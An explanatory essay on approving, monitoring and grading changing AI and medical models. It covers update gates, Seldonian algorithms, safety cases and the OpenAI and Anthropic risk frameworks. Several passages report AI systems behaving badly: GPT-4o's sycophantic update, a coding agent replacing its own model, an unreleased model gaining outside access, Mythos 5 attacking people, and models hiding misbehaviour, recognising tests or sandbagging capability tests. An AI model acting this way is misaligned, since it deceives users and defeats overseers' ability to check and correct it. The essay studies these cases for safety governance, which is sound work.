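*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) aims to speed up recovery by adjusting earlier predictions as the model learns. In one simulation, its ranges contained the true value 90.5% of the time, against a target of 90%, and had an average width of 2.9. Four methods that didn't adjust earlier predictions had widths of 3.9 to 6.3. Faster adaptation reduces the time a group spends with poor ranges, but doesn't guarantee that every group benefits.

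### The sepsis model that one hospital switched off

In spring 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital had to respond to an alarm from the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone could establish the cause. The model, a widely used commercial product, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score runs from 0 to 100, and the hospital set its alert threshold at 6.

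*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

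The cause is less certain than the numbers. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, but they point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients on the wards.

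The cancellations can't fully explain the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The rest of the rise must come from sicker new patients, a changed relation, or both.

Michigan didn't need to settle this before pausing the alerts. Nurses had limited time, and as Wong and colleagues note, hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, so even accurate alerts might have prompted unsuitable care. A higher threshold would have reduced alerts but, like an intercept shift, left the ranking of patients unchanged. If fever had become a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis, some patients with bacterial sepsis would have dropped below the threshold while patients with COVID-19 stayed above it. Hospitals may also be unable to repair a commercial model themselves because, as Davis and colleagues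 warn, some licences forbid local recalibration and retraining.

### What a switch-off needs

A hospital can switch a model off safely only if staff know what to do instead. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* recommends that clinics have written manual procedures, since an outage can happen when a decision is urgent. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* warns that withdrawing a system or restoring an old version can create risks, because other software may depend on the current version and clinicians may have adapted to it. It suggests restricting a system to defined settings before withdrawing it completely. For example, a hospital might pause sepsis alerts only on COVID-19 wards.

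Before release, the team should therefore:

1. Write the manual procedure, check that enough staff are available to follow it, and practise it.
2. Name someone who can order a switch-off at any hour, and agree what would justify one.
3. Test that the system can stop without disrupting the patient record.
4. Decide how to tell users, so that nobody mistakes the absence of an alert for good news.
5. Keep the model running in shadow mode where that is safe, and set the conditions for turning it back on.

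At the invented hospital, nurses could work without a model by calling discharged patients whose clinic has closed, which would take 950 calls a month. Staff would still have to count readmissions in each group, because a manual procedure can also fail one group more than another.

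## Approving one update after another

Recalibrating a model, retraining it or restoring an earlier version puts a different model into use, so the replacement should first pass an update gate. Most gates allow the replacement to be slightly worse than the current model on some measure, because a test can't reliably detect small differences and the update may bring other benefits. Cursor, for example, checks for a significant decline before each release of its coding model. Even if each approval is reasonable, the system can still get steadily worse over a series of updates.

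### How acceptable updates add up

Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, and its approval gate accepts any version that is at most one percentage point worse than the one it replaces. Ten updates in a row could each lower accuracy by one point and pass, leaving the model right in 80% of cases. The same gate would have rejected the tenth update as a direct replacement for the original model.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is higher for software because a company can produce a new version far more easily than a new drug.

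They simulated a series of medical classifiers and judged each by its sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). A new version was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. In the first simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. Each update met the standard, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. One gate compared each proposal only with the latest approved version. After 200 rounds under that gate, specificity had fallen from the original model's 78.7% to 71.9%, and sensitivity from 78.8% to 71.5%.

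The simulated company proposed only bad trades, so the result doesn't show how common bio-creep is. But a real company could drift the same way unintentionally, for example by repeatedly making its model cheaper or simpler.

Chance adds to the problem. If a gate wrongly passes 5% of bad versions, the chance that at least one of 20 independent bad versions gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the gate looks only at the latest version, the bad one then becomes the standard for the next.

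### Choosing the comparison and the error budget

Comparing every new version with the original limits the total loss, but a system that has improved since its release can lose most of its gains and still pass. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the final specificity under four policies.

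| Proposed versions | Keep the first model | Compare with the latest | Compare with the original | Compare with all, on an error budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A series of bad trades | 78.7% | 71.9% | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Improvement, then alternating decline and improvement | 69.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 79.9% |
| The same model retrained on more and more data | 68.8% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.4% |

Under the policy in the last column, a new version must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The gate tests it against the oldest first and stops at the first failure. An error budget caps the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this budget, which becomes available again once the test is more than 15 rounds old. Without this reuse, the budget would eventually run out and the gate would reject every new version. If the team divides the budget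 equally, each test is allowed a 1.3% chance of passing a bad version.

This policy did well in all three simulations, but when new versions are nearly always better, strict approval rules delay the improvements for patients. In the third simulation, average sensitivity over the 40 rounds was 82.5% with the budget, compared with 92.2% when every version went straight into use.

Strict tests also need more data. If a team wants at most a 5% chance of any bad approval across 20 gates, it can allow each gate a 0.25% chance. To keep a 90% chance of passing a version that should pass, each test then needs about twice as many cases as it would if it allowed a 5% chance.

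The test cases for each update should be new. Suppose developers try 20 versions on the same 1,000 cases, and every version has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 91.8% by chance, and the developers may mistake the extra 1.8 points for progress. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each version only on data collected after the company proposed it.

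For the invented hospital, that rule limits how often the model can change. With monthly updates, each gate would have only 1,000 new patients from group B, and a two-point change in their readmission rate would be barely twice the standard error. With quarterly updates, the same change would be more than three and a half times the standard error. Running the old and new versions on the same patients also helps, because chance variation in who is readmitted affects both results.

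The error budget works only while good versions stay better than bad ones. In another simulation, each proposed version was worse on average than the current one but better at certain times. The budgeted gate approved some of these versions, and the resulting specificity averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for the model that never changed. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is fairly stable before using the method. They also suggest that human experts could review the system in depth every couple of years, with the automatic gate handling updates in between.

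An update meant to make a system fairer also needs a check before approval. When Narla adjusted cut-offs to equalise the rates of positive predictions, the gap between those rates widened in three of the four cases where it had been below 5 points.

### A gate that can refuse

An ordinary training procedure always returns a model, however bad the data. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose procedures that may decline to return one. They call them Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines the unwanted behaviour and sets the acceptable risk of getting it:

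Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a the training procedure and a(D) the model it returns. The function g measures how far the model exceeds the user's limit, so a positive value means that it behaves unacceptably. The user also chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance that the procedure returns such a model. A typical design works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find one candidate that performs well and looks likely to pass.
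3. Use the second part, which played no role in choosing the candidate, to calculate an upper bound on its unwanted behaviour.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise report "no solution found".

For example, a team might want a failure rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size, gives the bound

upper bound = observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

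where n is the number of test cases. Suppose the candidate fails in 3% of them. With 2,000 cases the bound is 3% + 2.7% = 5.7%, so the procedure refuses the candidate. With 5,000 cases it is 3% + 1.7% = 4.7%, and the candidate passes. The turning point is about 3,750 cases. The invented hospital discharges that many patients from group A in less than two weeks, but needs nearly four months for group B.

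Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound. With 2,000 cases, a bound based on Student's t-test, which Thomas and colleagues also use, would be about 3.6%, and the candidate would pass. But the t-test bound relies on an approximation, so they call procedures that use it "quasi-Seldonian".

They tested the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, using entrance-exam scores to predict university grades. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page on the research, reports a difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions had to keep the difference below 0.05, and they did so without ever returning "no solution found".

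In a second experiment, the procedure adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes. It could improve on the first treatment after one to five months of data, and in 200 trials it never made low blood sugar more common. A standard method often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. In one variation, Thomas and colleagues required that high blood sugar not increase. All 27 policies available to the procedure would have broken that limit or made the overall result worse, and it correctly rejected them every time.

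*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same structure to language models that learn from people's ratings. Its method returns a model only if the held-out data establish that the candidate is safe enough.

When the procedure is used to approve updates, refusing one usually leaves the current model in place, which isn't always safe. In the hypothetical hospital, the current model already underestimates readmissions in group B by half, so staff would need the manual procedure from the previous section while they looked for a better version.

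Repeated use weakens the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues warn that if a team runs the procedure k times, the chance of approving at least one unacceptable model can be as high as kδ. For twenty runs at δ = 5%, that limit is 100%, so nothing is guaranteed. If the runs are independent and every candidate is unacceptable, the chance is 64%. The risk also grows when a team responds to a refusal by testing more candidates on the same held-out cases.

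### When the population changes after the test

The Seldonian guarantee assumes that future cases will come from the same population as the test cases. At the invented hospital, a gate could have passed the model just before readmissions in group B doubled, because the O:E ratio was still 1.0 in both groups. The test result would have been correct for past cases but no use for predicting how the model would perform after the change.

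Several extensions relax the assumption, each for a particular kind of change. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) allows the proportions of different groups to change. The user gives the new proportions or a range for each, and the procedure reweights the test cases and checks the worst mix in that range. For example, suppose a model fails for 2% of one group and 12% of another. The overall failure rate is 3% if the second group makes up 10% of cases, 4% if it makes up 20%, and 6% if it makes up 40%. With a limit of 5%, the model could pass if the user expects the second group to stay below 20%, but not if it might reach 40%.

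The method assumes that nothing changes within a group, so it wouldn't have helped the invented hospital, where only the rates within the groups changed.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, handle gradual change by testing a forecast of performance instead of its past average. If a system fails in 2%, 3% and 4% of cases in successive months, the average is 3%, but the trend points to 5% next month. The method works only when change is smooth, because a sudden event such as the closure of a clinic could not have been forecast from earlier readmissions.

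*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a gate that adjusts its own strictness, approving updates quickly while conditions are stable and more cautiously when performance keeps dropping. The gate can also have the system abstain, which counts as a fixed loss representing, for example, a doctor's time. Feng proves that the average loss stays below the loss from abstaining plus a chosen margin. The proof requires a limit on how much conditions can change from one period to the next, and correct outcomes for a random sample of patients in each period. It also assumes that somebody can handle the cases the system declines.

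*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts the Seldonian guarantee, which caps the probability that the chosen model exceeds the risk limit, with newer methods that cap only the expected loss. A cap on expected loss can allow a bad version, since nine versions with a failure rate of 1% and a tenth with 41% average 5%. In return, the paper's own method can use a model that would be unsafe by itself, because it filters the model's actions to control the risk.

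The choice of limit also matters. Asiaee and Aryan's result implies that a change in outcome rates alone can make a system violate a limit on statistical parity, but not a limit on error rates.

### Auditing a model whose owner may change it

An outside auditor may have no control over which updates are approved. An audit can take months, and the owner may want to replace the model before the audit ends. Under earlier methods, the owner could not change the model's answers on the audited cases, so in practice the model could hardly change at all.

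Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, look for a way to permit more updates. The auditor sees a sample of cases with the current model's decisions, but not the model. The owner tells the auditor what kind of model will come next, such as a small neural network in place of a simple formula. The auditor estimates the current gap in positive decisions between two groups and identifies which of the possible new models would have nearly the same gap. The owner can switch to any of those without changing the audited result.

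They distinguish two tasks. A weak audit has to find only one suitable replacement, while a strong audit has to find all of them. For a weak audit with a finite list of candidate models, the number of cases needed is, up to a constant factor,

m = (18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ)

where ε is the acceptable error in the gap, N the number of candidates and δ the chance that the audit fails. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 candidates, the formula gives about 86,000 cases. A million candidates raise it only to about 136,000, but halving ε quadruples it. Since statistical parity depends on decisions alone, the auditor doesn't have to wait for outcomes.

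The required sample size grows with the flexibility of the new models. If they could reproduce every possible pattern of decisions on any number of cases, no finite sample would be enough. Real models have a limited number of parameters, so a finite sample can be enough, though very large models may still need impractically large ones. Checking parity never requires a richer description of the models than learning their behaviour does. For example, classifiers that draw a straight line through a chart of age and gender can label three suitable points in eight ways, but only five of these differ in how they treat the two groups.

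In tests on criminal-justice and student records, Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple model with a neural network or a random forest (a collection of decision trees). With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on the criminal-justice records and 0.8 on the student records, so the formula seems conservative.

An audit like this preserves any gap it finds, even an unfair one. It also checks only the property the auditor chose. The invented hospital's model, for example, has perfect parity despite its error in group B. If the population changes after the audit, someone has to draw a new sample.

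### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o passed an approval gate that had no limit on flattery. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of users' feedback, the model's memory and fresher data. In its review, OpenAI concluded that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from users' ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

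The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and tests for problems such as deception served mainly to track progress. Staff had discussed sycophancy for a while, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI trusted its good test results over these testers' vague doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call". The trial with a small group of users was also a weaker check than it seemed, because it relied partly on the kind of ratings the update had trained the model to earn.

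The problem was clear by the Sunday after the release. Late that night, staff reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Restoring the previous version then took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, so even a few days of bad behaviour could reach many people.

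OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an early phase that users could join to give feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

Letting an expert block a release because of a doubt gives up some statistical rigour, because nobody can calculate how often such doubts are mistaken. But the alternative is to rely on measures chosen in advance, and Thomas and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover behaviour the user never considered. Delaying an update for a week to investigate a doubt would usually do little harm.

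A gate also needs an owner with sole authority to approve updates, because AI agents can now change models without being asked. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), for example, a coding agent replaced the model it ran on.

### Plans approved in advance

In medicine, the regulator has traditionally had a say in whether an update goes ahead, since a significant change to an approved device could require a new application. The FDA's predetermined change control plans are meant to avoid this. The manufacturer sets out its future changes in the plan, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

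So far few companies have used the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis. Of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Of these plans, 90% reported a list of changes, 83% a method for making them, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an assessment of the impact. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity". They found that companies with different levels of experience could get plans authorised, so the obstacle is still unclear.

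Authorising a plan doesn't by itself prevent bio-creep. When the FDA first proposed such plans in 2019, it did not specify a design for the test that each change must pass, and Feng and colleagues wrote their paper to fill that gap. A plan that lets every version be one point worse than the last would permit the decline they describe. A careful plan would specify which versions to compare each update with, the largest total loss allowed, the error budget and the source of new test data.

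Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argued in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* that regulators should prioritise continuous risk monitoring over planning for future changes to an algorithm. They said that risks such as drift and models treating similar patients differently need monitoring whether or not the algorithm is locked. The invented hospital supports their case, since its model never changed.

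Supporters of advance plans can reply that monitoring detects a bad update only after patients have been exposed to it. At the invented hospital, the alarm rule described earlier takes about three months to detect a two-point rise in group B, and staff must wait another 30 days for outcomes. If the model changed every month, three newer versions would have replaced the faulty one by then, and staff would struggle to tell which version caused the rise. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for a gate when updates are frequent and outcomes take a long time to arrive, though it is the only protection against changes in the world, which a gate cannot stop.

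The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or lending, to go through a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification (Article 43(4)). This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Colorado's 2024 act had a similar exemption. Article 15(4) of the EU Act requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, following a written monitoring plan.

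An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported the delay that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The exemption in Article 43(4) depends heavily on how the provider first describes what may change. If that description limits only the size of each update, a long series of permitted updates could produce a system very different from the one assessed. Providers can prevent this by also limiting the total change from the assessed version, both overall and for each group.

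## Setting safety levels and revising them

Any limit on a system's errors needs a reason. The invented hospital tolerates an error of two percentage points because its score only decides which patients get a phone call. If the score decided who could leave intensive care, the same error might kill people. A safety level records this kind of judgement. It states the harm the system could do, the evidence and safeguards that harm calls for, and who may change the level. Nobody can tell whether the evidence is enough unless the team has stated the harm. If the team doesn't state who may change the level, that decision tends to fall to whoever most wants to keep the system running.

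### Levels based on failure rates

The best-known safety levels come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems that dates from the late 1990s. Engineers first assess how bad the harm from a hazard would be, how often people come near it, and whether they could escape. They then assign a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, to the function that guards against the hazard, such as stopping a press when a hand enters. For a function that works continuously or often, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures.

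| Level | Dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | For one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,200 years |

The required hours come from the 3/n limit used for isolated tests, with n counted in hours. A fleet of 1,000 machines could collect the 3 million hours for SIL 2 in about four months, but a single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

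Engineers seldom show that a system meets a safety level through operating time alone. For hardware, they calculate the failure rate from the known rates of the parts. For software, the standard prescribes methods of specification, coding and review that get stricter with each level. Those methods suit a learned model poorly because nobody writes its rules line by line. The 2010 edition also advises against AI-based fault correction from SIL 2 upwards. The case for a learning system's safety therefore depends more than most on its record in use, and each update makes that record weaker evidence about the current system.

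Suppose a control system makes one safety-relevant decision an hour and has run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Its developers replay the logs and find that a new version decides differently in 2% of cases. The old hours are still evidence about the 98% of cases where the two versions agree. But if one in 10,000 of the changed decisions is dangerous, they add two failures per million hours (0.02 × 0.0001), and the upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures rises from one per million hours to three. The developers need new evidence to find out how many of the changed decisions are dangerous, because replaying the logs only shows how often the versions differ.

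The cautious policy is to reset the count of operating hours to zero after each change. A model that gets a new version every five hours, as Cursor's Composer sometimes does, could then reach SIL 2 only if 600,000 copies ran at once.

### Tying a level to live evidence

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, is based on a safety case (an evidence-based argument that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use) rather than a failure rate. The standard calls for safety performance indicators, which are measures with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the argument. For example, a claim that a car detects pedestrians in time to stop might have an indicator that counts late detections. If the count passes its threshold, the claim is no longer supported, even if no pedestrian has yet stepped into the road.

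*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed keeping the whole argument up to date in this way. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to the most capable AI models. Software links each claim to its indicators and, when an indicator fails, flags that claim and every claim that depends on it. People must then change the system, restrict its use or find a better argument. The 2024 paper demonstrates the method on a template safety case about cyberattacks, which shows that the method can be written down but not how well it would work in a busy company.

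One branch of such a case for the invented hospital might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Nurses can safely use the score to choose whom to phone |
| Supporting claim | In group B, the readmission rate is no more than two points above the prediction |
| Indicator | Readmissions within 30 days among one week's discharges from group B, about 233 patients |
| Threshold | More than 37, when the model predicts 23 |
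| Response | From that day, nurses phone everyone in group B whatever the score, and staff look for the cause |
| Who can restore the claim | The hospital's safety committee |

Chance alone would push the count past 37 about once in ten years. If group B's rate doubles, a week's discharges lead to about 47 readmissions on average, and the first full week has about a 93% chance of crossing the threshold. Staff will have that week's full count 37 days after the change, once its last patients are 30 days past discharge. If the count crosses the threshold, the supporting claim fails, and so does the main claim as it applies to group B. Nurses can keep using the score for group A, because other evidence supports that part of the argument. This indicator would usually miss a rise to 12%, so the claim needs a second indicator that covers two months of discharges.

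From an alarm alone, staff would learn only that readmissions had risen. With the safety case, they have also decided in advance, when nobody was under pressure, what they must stop doing if that happens. Similarly, OpenAI paused in September 2026 because an assumption in its safety case had failed.

### How OpenAI grades its models

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold the companies to account. Like integrity levels, the frameworks tie safeguards to possible harm, but the companies grade what a model can do, or the risk it poses, rather than how often it fails.

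OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model would be High if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

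OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are necessary. The company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. To keep up with frequent releases, OpenAI combines automated tests with occasional deeper studies.

The cybersecurity grade has already gone up once. In August 2026, an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during an internal test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and began rewriting its safety rules. The company already thought its Astra model might be Critical. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach that level, and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

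The levels describe a model's ability, so better safeguards do not lower them. New evidence can lead OpenAI to reassess a model. The Decoder notes that OpenAI also reserves the right to relax a level's requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. Under the framework, OpenAI must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer.

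OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI is to reassess its model reports every six months and review the framework every year.

Since the autumn, OpenAI has added reviews at each stage of a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in a sealed environment. When staff begin to use the model, the company monitors it closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its makers intend. After release, the company guards against large-scale misuse and misbehaviour. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

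In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case for training also has to cover a model that changes while the case is in force, and live indicators would be most useful for this.

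### How Anthropic grades risk

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In May 2025 the company applied the third level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. This is a sensible rule for raising a level, since waiting for proof could mean running a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

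The company now also publishes risk reports, which rate the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. The first two appeared in February and August 2026. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), argues from eight claims that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Other claims are that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably stop most harmful attempts.

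Much of the argument depends on Claim 1, because finding little misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little if models can't hide it, but much weaker evidence if they can. Anthropic lists this dependence among the report's limitations, along with the chance that models recognise tests more often than it believes. It also published the report before reviewing the transcripts of the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people.

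This kind of rating can rise because of new evidence or a fault in a safeguard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the document, notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". A rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous requests). During those months, the company's risk assessment relied on a safeguard that was partly missing. A simple check, such as sending a known dangerous request through each filter daily, might have exposed the gap within a day.

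| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the grade describes | What a model can do | The risk that remains with safeguards in place |
| What raises it | Tests that show a model has crossed a threshold | A more capable model, or a newly found weakness |
| What can lower it | New tests of ability | Better safeguards or stronger evidence |
| Frequency of review | At each major release, and every six months for reports on models | Every six months so far |

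A grade for a system's ability is easier to check, and a company can't lower it by promising better safeguards. A grade for the risk that remains after safeguards is closer to what the public wants to know, but it depends on more judgements, and a mistake in any of them can make the grade wrong.

### Why METR agreed with a rating it found poorly supported

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the August report's case on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were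 not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reasons people agree on a safety rating matter as much as whether they agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous tendency, a 1% chance of being able to act on it successfully, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05%. If a successor has a 50% chance of being able to act and nothing else changes, the risk is 2.5%, fifty times higher. A rating that relies on a model's inability to act therefore needs to be tied to a capability test, and it should lapse if the test shows that the next model is able to act.

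METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's first report, where the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". The company also didn't account for the fact that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

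The August report's section on the same subject also got a mixed review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. An early-warning threshold is useful only if someone notices when a model crosses it, and here two groups of specialists could disagree about whether that had happened, based on much the same evidence.

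### Can a developer be trusted with its own limits?

Safety thresholds tend to come under pressure just when they matter, because they don't constrain a developer until a system fails them. OpenAI's framework had not specified safeguards for Critical models, and it required the company to halt development of any such model until it had. In 2026 the company was therefore writing these rules when it already had a model that would need to meet them. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary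 for flexibility.

Amodei has a point, since early limits were partly guesses and a team that can never correct a bad limit will end up ignoring it. But a team can correct limits without excusing a system that has just failed one. It can set each limit before seeing the results, apply any new limit only to later versions, and publish the current system's result under both the old and new limits. OpenAI's duty to announce when it relaxes a safeguard is a similar but weaker rule.

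Another protection is to raise the safety level quickly and lower it slowly. The hospital could raise the level on the same day as a single alarm, but lower it again only with 95% confidence that the readmission rate is less than two percentage points above the prediction. If the prediction of 10% is correct, group B needs about 1,900 patients for a 90% chance of passing that test. Collecting their results would take three months, including the 30-day wait for outcomes.

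The drawback is that each false alarm does more harm. If 20 indicators each gave one false alarm in ten years, the hospital would have two a year, each followed by three months of restrictions, and the system would spend about 40% of its time at a stricter level unnecessarily. Only a few indicators should therefore be able to raise the level by themselves, while the others should start an investigation.

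Some harms never get an indicator. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria limit tracking to catastrophes, and the company says it handles lesser harms by other means. They would exclude GPT-4o's flattery, or 100 extra readmissions a month in one group of patients. The legal framework's threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, but because it applies to a single incident, it would still miss harm that accumulates gradually across patients.

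An indicator can also come too late. In OpenAI's framework, one sign that an AI system has reached the Critical level for self-improvement is that, for several months, it produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, perhaps four weeks. By the time three months had confirmed this pace, three new generations would already exist. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The leading indicator should appear earlier, but it is harder to measure, and a model might deliberately do badly in the test. Under the framework, testers should then assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

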